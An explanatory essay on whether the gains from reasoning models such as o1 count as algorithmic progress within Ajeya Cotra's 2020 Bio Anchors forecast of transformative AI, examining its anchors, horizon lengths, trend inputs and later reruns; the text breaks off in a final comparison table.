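# Do Reasoning Models Count as Algorithmic Progress or Break Compute-Anchored AI Forecasts?

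## How the 2020 forecast turns brain estimates into a date

Compute-anchored forecasting predicts when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could pay for that much computation. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors, which she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The report uses the human brain and its evolution as reference points for the computation that transformative AI would need. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's median date for it was about 2050.

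Starting in late 2024, AI companies made their models much more capable with a new training method that needed little extra training compute. People who know Cotra's 2020 report disagree about how this affects its forecast. Some count the gains as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and her calculation already has a term for that. Others think the gains undermine her measure of the distance to transformative AI, which is the compute needed to train it with 2020 methods.

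### Training, inference and reasoning models

The forecast measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures how fast a machine or a brain works. The totals are so large that forecasters compare them by order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra treated it as the largest training run of 2019.

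Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, which are set during training. For a language model, the first and traditionally largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The model gets feedback about once per word. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra estimated would take a human about 3,000 years to read.

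In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a game or a maths problem, and gets a score. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. Sometimes the score comes only at the end of a long attempt, so getting a single score can take a lot of computation.

Running the finished model also uses computation, called inference compute. It grows with the length of the model's output because each token requires another pass through the network.

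A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, placed among the top 500 US students on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad, and was more accurate than human PhDs on a set of physics, biology and chemistry problems. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes two charts from the release. Accuracy on the olympiad qualifier rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute in one chart, and at least as well with the logarithm of inference compute in the other. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying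 compute by the same factor. Together, the charts meant that longer thinking could substitute for more training. OpenAI announced a successor, o3, that December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute.

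### The report's two questions

Cotra split the question of when transformative AI will arrive into two parts. The first is how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and the second is in what year some project could afford that compute. Epoch AI sets out both parts in a visual guide to the report.

The answer to the opening question is the 2020 training requirement. The forecast holds methods at their 2020 level to leave one fixed quantity to estimate, and it applies later advances separately, as a discount on that quantity.

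The forecast depends on the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky writes that transformative AI would probably follow if somebody could pay for all the brute-force training on the key tasks. He adds that this could fail because a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters. That last step may be prohibitively hard for a task like original scientific research.

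### The formula for the neural-network anchors

Cotra put most of her probability on what she called the neural-network hypotheses. They start from a model that does about as much computation per second as a human brain, and they estimate its training cost with this formula:

**Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)**

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a human processes in one second, such as three or four words of text when reading. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because the architectures of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's, so F is centred on 10¹⁶.

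P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass. Cotra thought that between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second would keep up with human speech and reactions. She settled on a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience the model needs to get one signal of whether a change to it helped. It is measured in human-equivalent time, as subjective seconds per horizon. The last factor, K × P^α, is the number of horizons, or pieces of feedback, that training requires. Cotra took α to be about 0.8 based on published scaling studies, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

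Her worked example is a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She supposed that its brain size would have to be between a bee's and a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and that an hour of play would show whether it had become a better learner. Raising 3 × 10⁹ to the power 0.8 gives about 4 × 10⁷, and multiplying by a K of 1,700 gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ horizons. Each horizon lasts 3,600 subjective seconds and each second uses 10¹¹ FLOP, so training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices. She was not surprised that nobody had yet demonstrated such a model, since it would not be worth much.

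Now scale that model up to her transformative size and leave the horizon at one hour. F and P each grow by a factor of 100,000, and the number of horizons grows by 10,000. The total is about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. (Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions together, not single values, so her published medians differ somewhat from what this kind of hand calculation gives.)

Everything else being equal, the answer is proportional to H, the number she knew least about. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. For the low end, several researchers she spoke to found it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training compute, and prediction gives feedback almost continuously. For the high end, she argued that a model that could replace scientists or take on arbitrary jobs would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as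 people do, while the standard training algorithm needs vastly more examples than a person. She doubted that researchers would design a better algorithm by hand. She thought it more likely that training would have to find a model with its own efficient way of learning, much as natural selection produced animals that learn efficiently, and it took something like a generation for selection to favor a better learner over a worse one. She also listed ways researchers might avoid this problem by using short feedback to train models for long tasks.

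### The six anchors and their weights

Because H was so uncertain, Cotra split the neural-network hypothesis into three, with short, medium and long horizons. She then added three hypotheses that use biology in other ways. Each of the six has a median training requirement and a weight, which is her probability that the hypothesis's distribution for the minimum requirement is roughly right.

| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
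|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes per signal | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks per signal | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, 1.7 weeks to 32 years per signal | 10³⁸ | 15% |
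| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra raised this estimate by a factor of 1,000, partly because existing models needed much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and partly because human-made artefacts tend to take far more resources to produce than their natural counterparts.

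Even then she found the result hard to believe, because if so little compute were enough, some well-funded company would probably have already built a transformative model, or at least something of enormous economic value. So she ruled out every requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and discounted those from there to 10²⁷, with smaller discounts for higher requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed.

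For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, that adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She treated this as close to an upper limit, because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution spent on them.

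The genome anchor returns to the formula but sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in human DNA, and keeps a horizon of one to 32 years. The reasoning is that evolution searched over small genomes that build large brains rather than over the brains directly. Cotra was sceptical that researchers could quickly design anything so compact. She kept the anchor mostly as a guess at how much of a network's training would have to involve long horizons.

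In AXRP's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra said that the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. A forecast that wide is hard to refute with any single training result, which partly explains why people disagree about whether reasoning models refute the report.

### What somebody could afford

In 2020 nobody could pay for anything near 10³⁴ FLOP. In the report, three yearly trends close this gap, one by lowering the compute required and two by raising the compute available.

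Algorithmic progress lowers the compute requirement. Cotra's main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold over that period, halving about every 16 months. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasoning for assuming slower progress, which was that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had a transformative model to optimise. Cotra chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, a pace that later measurements suggest was much too slow. She also capped the total improvement at between two and five orders of magnitude. She said she had given algorithmic progress less thought than any other component of the model.

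Cotra expected cheaper hardware to halve the price of computation every 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI, she expected this trend to level off after about six orders of magnitude of improvement.

She also expected spending to grow, from a $1 billion training run by 2025 to one of about $100 billion by 2040, doubling roughly every two years. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, using the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as precedents for that scale.

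### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often combine better algorithms and bigger training runs into one number called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. If new methods let a developer reach any given level of capability with a tenth of the compute, then a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ of effective compute measured against the old methods. Lowering the compute requirement by a factor of ten is therefore equivalent to raising the effective supply by the same factor. Epoch AI uses this definition and lists the first reasoning models as an example of the software progress it covers.

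The corresponding measure for a single innovation is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduces it for improvements that developers add after the main training run. Researchers measure how well a model trained with some amount of compute, C, performs with and without the innovation. They then estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the innovation would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′ divided by C. Suppose a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a test without the innovation and 60% with it. If a model without the innovation would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 60%, the compute-equivalent gain is ten.

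The figure applies to a particular test and scale. If an innovation helps large models more than small ones, its gain grows with the size of the run, so no single multiplier describes it. Epoch AI makes this point about software progress in general, and suspects that much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations that help more at larger scales.

### Where the lines cross

The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra weighted most heavily, illustrates how the forecast produces a date. It requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020, and she assumed this requirement would halve every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. With prices halving every 2.5 years, it buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, so a $1 billion run comes to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, cheaper hardware and larger budgets together double the affordable compute about every thirteen months.

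| Year | FLOP required | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2043 | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The compute requirement stops falling in 2040, when algorithmic progress reaches its thousandfold limit, and available compute meets the requirement three years later. The 2043 run equals 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in effective compute, which is what the task would have required in 2020. The crossing comes later in Cotra's model because this arithmetic puts 2043 spending at about $500 billion, a little over the ceiling, and because her trends flatten gradually as they approach their limits instead of stopping abruptly.

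Small changes to the trends can move the date by decades. Hadshar ran the model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and kept Cotra's 2020 training requirement. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but they expected hardware prices to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. Their forecasts moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090.

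For each year, Cotra lowered her distribution of compute requirements to account for algorithmic progress by then. The share of the distribution that fell below the affordable amount of compute was the probability that somebody could train a transformative model by that year. She assumed that nobody would do so this century if the "none of these" case were true. Epoch AI reports the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra expected her forecasting model to be too optimistic about the near term, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too pessimistic about the far term, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She gave her overall median as 2050, a round number that avoids implying too much precision, and moved it to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats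 a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible.

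## What the 2020 report assumed about future methods

Cotra based her training requirement on the "algorithms and architectures of 2020", but she allowed for several years of invention and sketched much of the recipe for reasoning models herself. Taken literally, the phrase refers to the methods that produced GPT-3, run on a far larger scale, and critics have objected that such methods might never be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and an early critic of the report, expected a paradigm shift to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, he meant a change too different in kind for a term for algorithmic progress to cover. o1 might look like such a change if Cotra had assumed only the methods that existed in July 2020, the date on her draft.

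### Two to five years of work

Cotra asked what researchers could build with a given amount of compute, a measure she called technical difficulty. Tom Davidson, who later extended her model in a report for Open Philanthropy, explains that she counted an amount of compute as enough for a system if the experts of 2020 could have trained it after about two to five years of experimenting with that much compute and designing a training run.

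Cotra applied the same window when she judged the anchors. On the most literal reading of the genome anchor, researchers would have to design a network as compact as the genome within that window. The lifetime anchor could hold if they found a way in that time to train a brain-sized model on far less data than existing trends predict. Cotra doubted both anchors because she saw no quick way to do either, not because she objected to new methods in general.

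OpenAI announced o1 four years and two months after the date on the draft, near the end of the window. The people who built it also had far less compute than the experts Cotra imagined. Her short-horizon anchor, the lowest of the three neural-network anchors, has a median of 10³¹ FLOP. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, so the imagined experts could have run 10,000 experiments of that size with 0.25% of their compute. Reasoning training starts from a capable pretrained model, which the imagined experts could have had almost at once, while the real researchers had to wait for the hardware and the money.

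It therefore seems likely that Cotra's experts would have found reasoning training in time. But they might not have finished a transformative model, since that might take several more equally big inventions.

Cotra's 2020 training requirement allows for methods that experts would have found with two to five years of further work. If they would have found o1's method in that time, the requirement already includes it, and o1 neither lowers the requirement nor shows that it measured the wrong thing. The allowance makes no difference if progress is steady, because the requirement for each later year includes its own two to five years of further work. But if such a method produced a one-off jump in 2024, subtracting that jump from the 2020 requirement would, in principle, count it twice. In practice, the allowance affects Cotra's numbers mainly through the weights she gave the anchors, because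 she derived the numbers from brains and from the scaling behaviour of existing networks.

### The reasoning recipe in Part 3

Two passages in Part 3 of the report come close to describing how developers later trained reasoning models. One concerns models that predict what a programmer will type next, which several companies had by 2020. TabNine, for example, was OpenAI's GPT-2 trained further on about two million files of code. Cotra suggested improving such models with reinforcement learning. The reward would depend on whether the code ran without errors and whether it passed unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should. She added that a version of the model might write some of the tests.

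The passage is part of her argument that models trained on short feedback loops could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work. Her other examples are customer service, personal assistance and repetitive factory jobs. She did not present the passage's example as a route to transformative AI.

The other passage is about long decisions. People usually make important decisions by reasoning in short verbal steps, which they can list afterwards. Cotra's example is a founder who sells a company because the offer is more than the company is probably worth. To be worth that much, the company would need many more users, and the founder has no idea how to attract them. A model could learn to carry out steps of this size. Developers could then have it combine many steps in a long chain of deduction or a large search through alternatives, and train it to imitate the result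 of this slow process.

Cotra named systems that already worked like this, so the method was among the algorithms available in 2020. In Expert Iteration, an algorithm from 2017, a slow search finds good moves in a game, a network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go the same way.

Reasoning models still only partly match Cotra's description. In her version, the model learns to imitate the conclusion of a chain of reasoning, so it can skip the chain itself. A reasoning model writes out a chain every time it answers, so it uses much of its compute at inference, and Cotra was estimating only training compute.

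### Shorter horizons

Both passages belong to Cotra's discussion of the effective horizon length, H in her formula. Her forecast of algorithmic progress drew on different evidence. Besides the study of image classifiers, the forecast, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, cites software for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem, where solving time on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. It also cites a 2013 survey of six fields, with halving times between 13 and 36 months. These sources all track how much less computation a fixed task needed over time, not how often a learner gets feedback.

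Cotra listed composed reasoning as one of several ways to shorten the horizon. Training could use human approval in place of distant results, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. Skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. For example, a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would probably learn the rules of arithmetic and handle numbers of any length. In other cases, the long-range part of a task might need little training. OpenAI's Dota 2 system played the video game at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. It was so good at fast fighting that its mediocre strategy did not matter much.

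She thought that fully exploiting these possibilities would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how. She found it more plausible that horizons could be brought down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and she wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time. Her model kept the weights on horizon lengths fixed, so it leaves out this kind of improvement even though the text describes it.

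Reasoning models could therefore be read as early evidence that developers can train models for long tasks with short feedback, rather than as ordinary algorithmic progress or a paradigm break. On this reading, forecasters should move weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one. The table shows how much difference this shift makes. It converts horizons to tokens at three tokens per subjective second, the rate implied by Cotra's figures for GPT-3.

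| Anchor | Median horizon | Horizon in tokens | Median FLOP | Year compute suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 100 | 10³¹ | 2035 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 95,000 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2043 |
| Long | 1 year | 95 million | 10³⁸ | early 2060s |

The dates come from the same hand calculation as the 2043 crossing described earlier. Cotra assumed that the compute requirement halves every three years for the short-horizon anchor, up to a hundredfold reduction, and every two years for the long-horizon anchor, up to a ten-thousandfold reduction. For the long-horizon date, the calculation also limits spending to 1% of a US economy that starts at $21 trillion and grows 3% a year.

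Moving from the long median horizon to the short one reduces H by six orders of magnitude. The published compute medians differ by seven because Cotra rounded them and took them from whole distributions. Either difference moves the forecast date by more than 25 years. She thought a smaller reduction in H of two or three orders of magnitude was more likely, which would be enough to bring a horizon of months into the medium band.

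The effect on the combined forecast is much smaller, because the long-horizon anchor had only 15% of the weight. Moving all of that weight to the short-horizon anchor lowers the middle of the combined distribution by about one order of magnitude, from roughly 3 × 10³⁴ to near 3 × 10³³ FLOP. At the pace Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon anchor, algorithmic progress would take between six and seven years to produce the same reduction. Someone who had been confident in long horizons would have to revise their forecast much more.

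Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon makes little difference, because the forecast had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude and the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. That is fair for the combined median, but two of the anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, more than half that distance. The newsletter also argues that the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, has been ruled out because models already do tasks that take people hours. It cites METR, which measures the tasks AIs can complete by how long they take humans. Cotra's horizon is different because it concerns feedback during training. If models trained mostly on short feedback can do tasks that take people hours, that supports the short-horizon anchor.

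### How short is a reasoning model's horizon?

The horizon reading is also open to question because reasoning training does not obviously use short feedback. On AXRP in 2021, one of Cotra's examples of a single data point was spending an hour on a hard college-level maths problem and then checking the answer in the back of the book. A reasoning model does something close to this in training, and an hour falls in the medium band. If the comparison is right, moving from the long-horizon anchor to the medium one saves about three orders of magnitude instead of six.

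Cotra also distinguished a long horizon from a noisy signal. If a teacher reveals whether an answer was right only one time in ten, the learner needs more examples but can work through them in parallel. If a task takes many steps before any result appears, only rewards along the way shorten the wait, even if the final result is perfectly reliable. By this distinction, a verifier (a procedure that checks answers automatically) makes the signal less noisy, but the horizon is still as long as the attempt. She noted that horizons had been growing before 2020, from about seven seconds for Atari games in 2015 to between five and ten minutes for Dota and StarCraft. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning could continue that trend.

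However, H is an average over all of training, and a model like o1 first does an enormous amount of next-token prediction. Cotra described a view in which prediction takes most of the training compute and teaches the model most of the useful concepts, and a little extra training then turns those concepts into skills. Somebody with this view should have expected large gains from a small amount of reinforcement learning.

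On a rival view, even a small share of long-horizon data dominates the average horizon, because each data point requires so much experience. If 1% of data points each required a year of experience, the average would be at least three and a half days, still in the medium band. For the average to fall in the short band, no more than about one data point in 30,000 could require a year. Cotra began her research closer to this view and ended it very unsure.

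Her main argument for long horizons, though, was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. o1 became known for its results on exams and programming contests. These measure how well a model reasons about problems it can solve in one sitting, but provide little evidence about whether it could spend months getting better at a new job. So the first reasoning models are good evidence that long chains of thought do not need long-horizon training, but much weaker evidence that transformative AI can be built without it.

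### Breakthroughs and missing ingredients

Other parts of the report make it harder to fit reasoning models into its framework. Cotra divided algorithmic progress into two kinds. Incremental progress comes from steadily improving architectures and learning algorithms. "Breakthrough" progress makes a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been impossible or had needed an astronomical amount of compute. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, she uses the historical trends to estimate only the incremental kind.

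This definition is narrow, because a method that cut the compute requirement a thousandfold would not qualify if a large enough run could have succeeded without it. Reasoning training is a breakthrough in Cotra's sense only if earlier methods would have failed at any realistic scale, even after the several years of work on new methods that she allows for.

In the forecast, that possibility corresponds to the 10% chance that no anchor suffices. Cotra thought this might be true if the available training algorithms could not find a transformative model even among networks large enough to contain one, or if her estimates of model size and data were far too low. She thought somebody could defend 25% but did not see how to defend 50%. Her confidence came from the size of the evolution anchor, since she estimated that all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution.

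The calculation gives transformative AI no chance of arriving this century in those cases, an assumption she called somewhat conservative, so it excludes any breakthrough that would make it possible before 2100. If reasoning training were such a breakthrough and the whole 10% were redistributed proportionally among the other anchors, her probability for 2050 would rise only from 47% to about 52%. The increase would be much larger for someone who had given those cases 50% instead of 10%.

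The framework also left out data and environments, meaning the settings in which a model acts and is scored. Cotra gave the anchors 90% on the assumption that researchers have whatever data and environments they need. On AXRP she said a shortage of these might make transformative AI come later than forecast, even once the compute was affordable and researchers knew how to train the model. Davidson's extension for Open Philanthropy also leaves out data and environments.

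Reasoning training needs a large supply of problems with checkable answers. If the advance of 2024 came partly from companies collecting such problems and building ways to score answers, then part of the gain came from an input that the 2020 forecast assumed would be available. Supplying that input would remove a possible delay but would not lower the forecast's training requirement, so counting this part of the gain as algorithmic progress would make the forecast too optimistic.

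### What Cotra committed herself to

Cotra put a 90% probability on 2020 methods being enough at some scale, which could be as large as the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. She counted whatever researchers could devise within a few years as 2020 methods. She put 80% on the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, being enough, though she could see how someone else might say one third.

She did not commit to a particular training method. In a footnote, she explains that an anchor has succeeded if researchers find any training run whose compute falls squarely within its range, even if the run looks nothing like the one she sketched. A transformative reasoning model trained with 10³¹ FLOP of 2020-era compute would therefore be a success for the short-horizon anchor.

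Cotra also did not claim that the first transformative AI would come from one enormous training run. On AXRP she said that an easier route, combining specialised models with some hand-written code, might get there earlier. Epoch AI describes the forecast as a possible soft upper bound, because training a single giant model is an unusually brute-force approach and people would take an easier path if they found one. This reading protects the report from some criticism, but an upper bound doesn't show how much earlier the easier path will arrive, and Cotra also used 2050 as her median. Davidson's version leaves less room for unexpected methods, because it assumes that developers will improve and scale up methods within the current paradigm.

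Cotra said on AXRP that she gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it would require a real break from the past pattern, in which machine-learning models had always taken longer than people to learn the same task. Reasoning models have not obviously changed that pattern, since they learn from a great many scored attempts.

Reasoning models are a bigger problem for Cotra's numbers than for her assumptions about methods. She kept the weights on different horizon lengths fixed for the rest of the century and assumed the compute requirement would halve only every two to three and a half years. If reasoning training did shorten the effective horizon, it did so in 2024, at least five years before she thought such tactics were likely to mature. Neither the fixed weights nor the halving rate could reflect that change.

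## The case that reasoning gains are ordinary algorithmic progress

Defenders of Cotra's framework propose, roughly, to keep it and change her numbers. In their view, reasoning training let developers get more capability from each unit of training compute, as many earlier inventions had, and her forecast dates were decades too late because she expected such inventions to arrive slowly. They argue this from the meaning of algorithmic progress and from a comparison of her inputs with what happened after 2020.

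### A definition that ignores the method

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to train a model to a set level of performance, whatever the cause. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that this requirement has halved about every eight months, or 2.8× a year. Cleaner data, a new architecture or reinforcement learning could each lower it, and all would count equally. By this definition, reasoning training counts in the same way as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models.

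*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was part of a December 2025 dispute over how far to take this view. It estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year among models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The estimate varied with how the lines were averaged. An earlier study had found a factor of about 3 a year, but it covered only pretraining and stopped in 2023.

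Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the new figure was too high, partly because later models were more likely to have had reasoning training. The author asked how this differed from complaining that later models were more likely to use the transformer, which would simply be algorithmic progress. Shah replied that people had used training compute as a stand-in for what a capability costs, and that reasoning models weaken the link by moving some of the cost to inference. The author had raised the same possibility. They disagreed about how much of the cost the count leaves out, but neither argued that reasoning training is the wrong kind of improvement to count. Shah also agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress.

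The definition is a good reason to count reasoning gains as algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show that the forecast still holds, because it covers gains from any cause, including a paradigm break. If somebody found a way to train a transformative model on a laptop, that would count as a huge amount of algorithmic progress, but a forecast that extrapolated a steady trend would still be badly wrong. Cotra also needed a different measurement from the one in the MIRI post, which is about catching up with models that already exist. Her term concerns a model that nobody has trained, so there is no earlier training run to compare it with.

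Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which extends Bio Anchors, has the same tension. It counts every form of algorithmic progress within the current paradigm as effective compute, but its definition doesn't settle whether reasoning training belongs to that paradigm. Defenders need to show that the forecast gives sensible results once the algorithmic progress term has the right value.

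### Checking the inputs

Scott Alexander made this case in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2026. He argues that compute drove AI progress after 2020 much as Cotra expected, and that better methods have acted like a multiplier on compute rather than something that can't be compared with it. In his view, Cotra mainly got the size of the multiplier wrong. He took his figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compares the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements.

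Davidson kept the distribution of training requirements from Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast and added an economic model in which AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips, speeding up its own development. He also allowed spending to grow faster. His median date for AI that can do practically all cognitive work as well as a professional was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors by his reckoning. Open Philanthropy attributes about six years of the difference to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster spending. But for algorithmic progress, Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, noting that most measurements in specific fields showed doubling every one to two years. He thought a more aggressive assumption would bring the date forward by two to five years.

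The table compares Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 with Epoch AI's trends. The measured totals are the ones Alexander uses, and the figures for spending and hardware come from Crox. Each number is a yearly multiple.

| Input | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4× | about 2.5× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Length of training runs | not modelled | growing |
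| Physical compute | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2× to 1.4× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 2.3× to 2.6× | 10.7× |

Alexander's totals are slightly lower than those in the report card, where Crox puts physical compute growth at 4× to 5× a year and effective compute growth at about 12×. The 3.6× annual improvement that Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected is Epoch AI's figure for physical compute. Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.4×, and Crox gives 2.5× for Davidson's model, so the forecasts were further off than Alexander suggests.

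He says both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices. That seems fair for hardware, but for spending it depends on the period, because Cotra expected investment to surge before 2025 and grow more slowly afterwards. She forecast that the largest training run would grow from 10²³ FLOP in 2019 to 4 × 10²⁶ in 2025, which is 4× a year and slightly faster than the trend Epoch AI measured. So nearly all of her error up to 2025 was in algorithmic progress. If the measured trends continue past 2025, algorithms account for only a little over half of the yearly gap between her forecast and those trends, counted in orders of magnitude, and physical compute accounts for the rest.

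### Why the rate was so low

Cotra started from the AlexNet study's 16-month halving time and lengthened it. Besides the worry about narrow benchmarks, she thought that halving the compute needed to train a transformative model might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She warned that this adjustment involved a lot of judgment and that some readers might reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

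Most of the shortfall comes from her choice of study, and only a quarter to a third from her slowing its figure down. Halving every 16 months is 1.7× a year, so she would have been far below 3× even if she had copied that figure unchanged. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with task difficulty and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

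That may not be the full explanation, since a 2022 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the compute requirement halved about every nine months in image recognition too, a gain of 2.5× a year. The estimate rested on a single study of six networks, which was thin evidence even within its own field, but it was almost the only study of its kind that Cotra could find in 2020.

### The rerun that gives 2030

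Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's growth rates. This is the most persuasive item in the retrospective, but Crox also made one other change to the model.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is an average over Crox's scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035 and mostly assume that progress slows. Changing the growth rates alone moves the model's date by five or six years. To move it further, Crox cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured with 2022 algorithms. He judged that systems from late 2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he estimated that they were trained with about 10²⁷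 effective FLOP. He then applied Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP.

Reasoning models affected the rerun by helping to lower the training requirement. They didn't affect the 3× rate, which comes from data that ends in 2023. If o1 was more capable than that rate would predict for its compute, the extra capability was reflected in Crox's new requirement. The rerun is therefore poor evidence that a corrected rate of algorithmic progress can account for the full effect of reasoning models.

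Cotra's original model supports the defenders better. The hand calculation that put the crossing for her medium-horizon anchor in 2043 can be repeated using the measured rates, with the anchor kept at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

| Assumptions | Year compute suffices |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original trends | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year, up to her thousandfold limit | 2043 |
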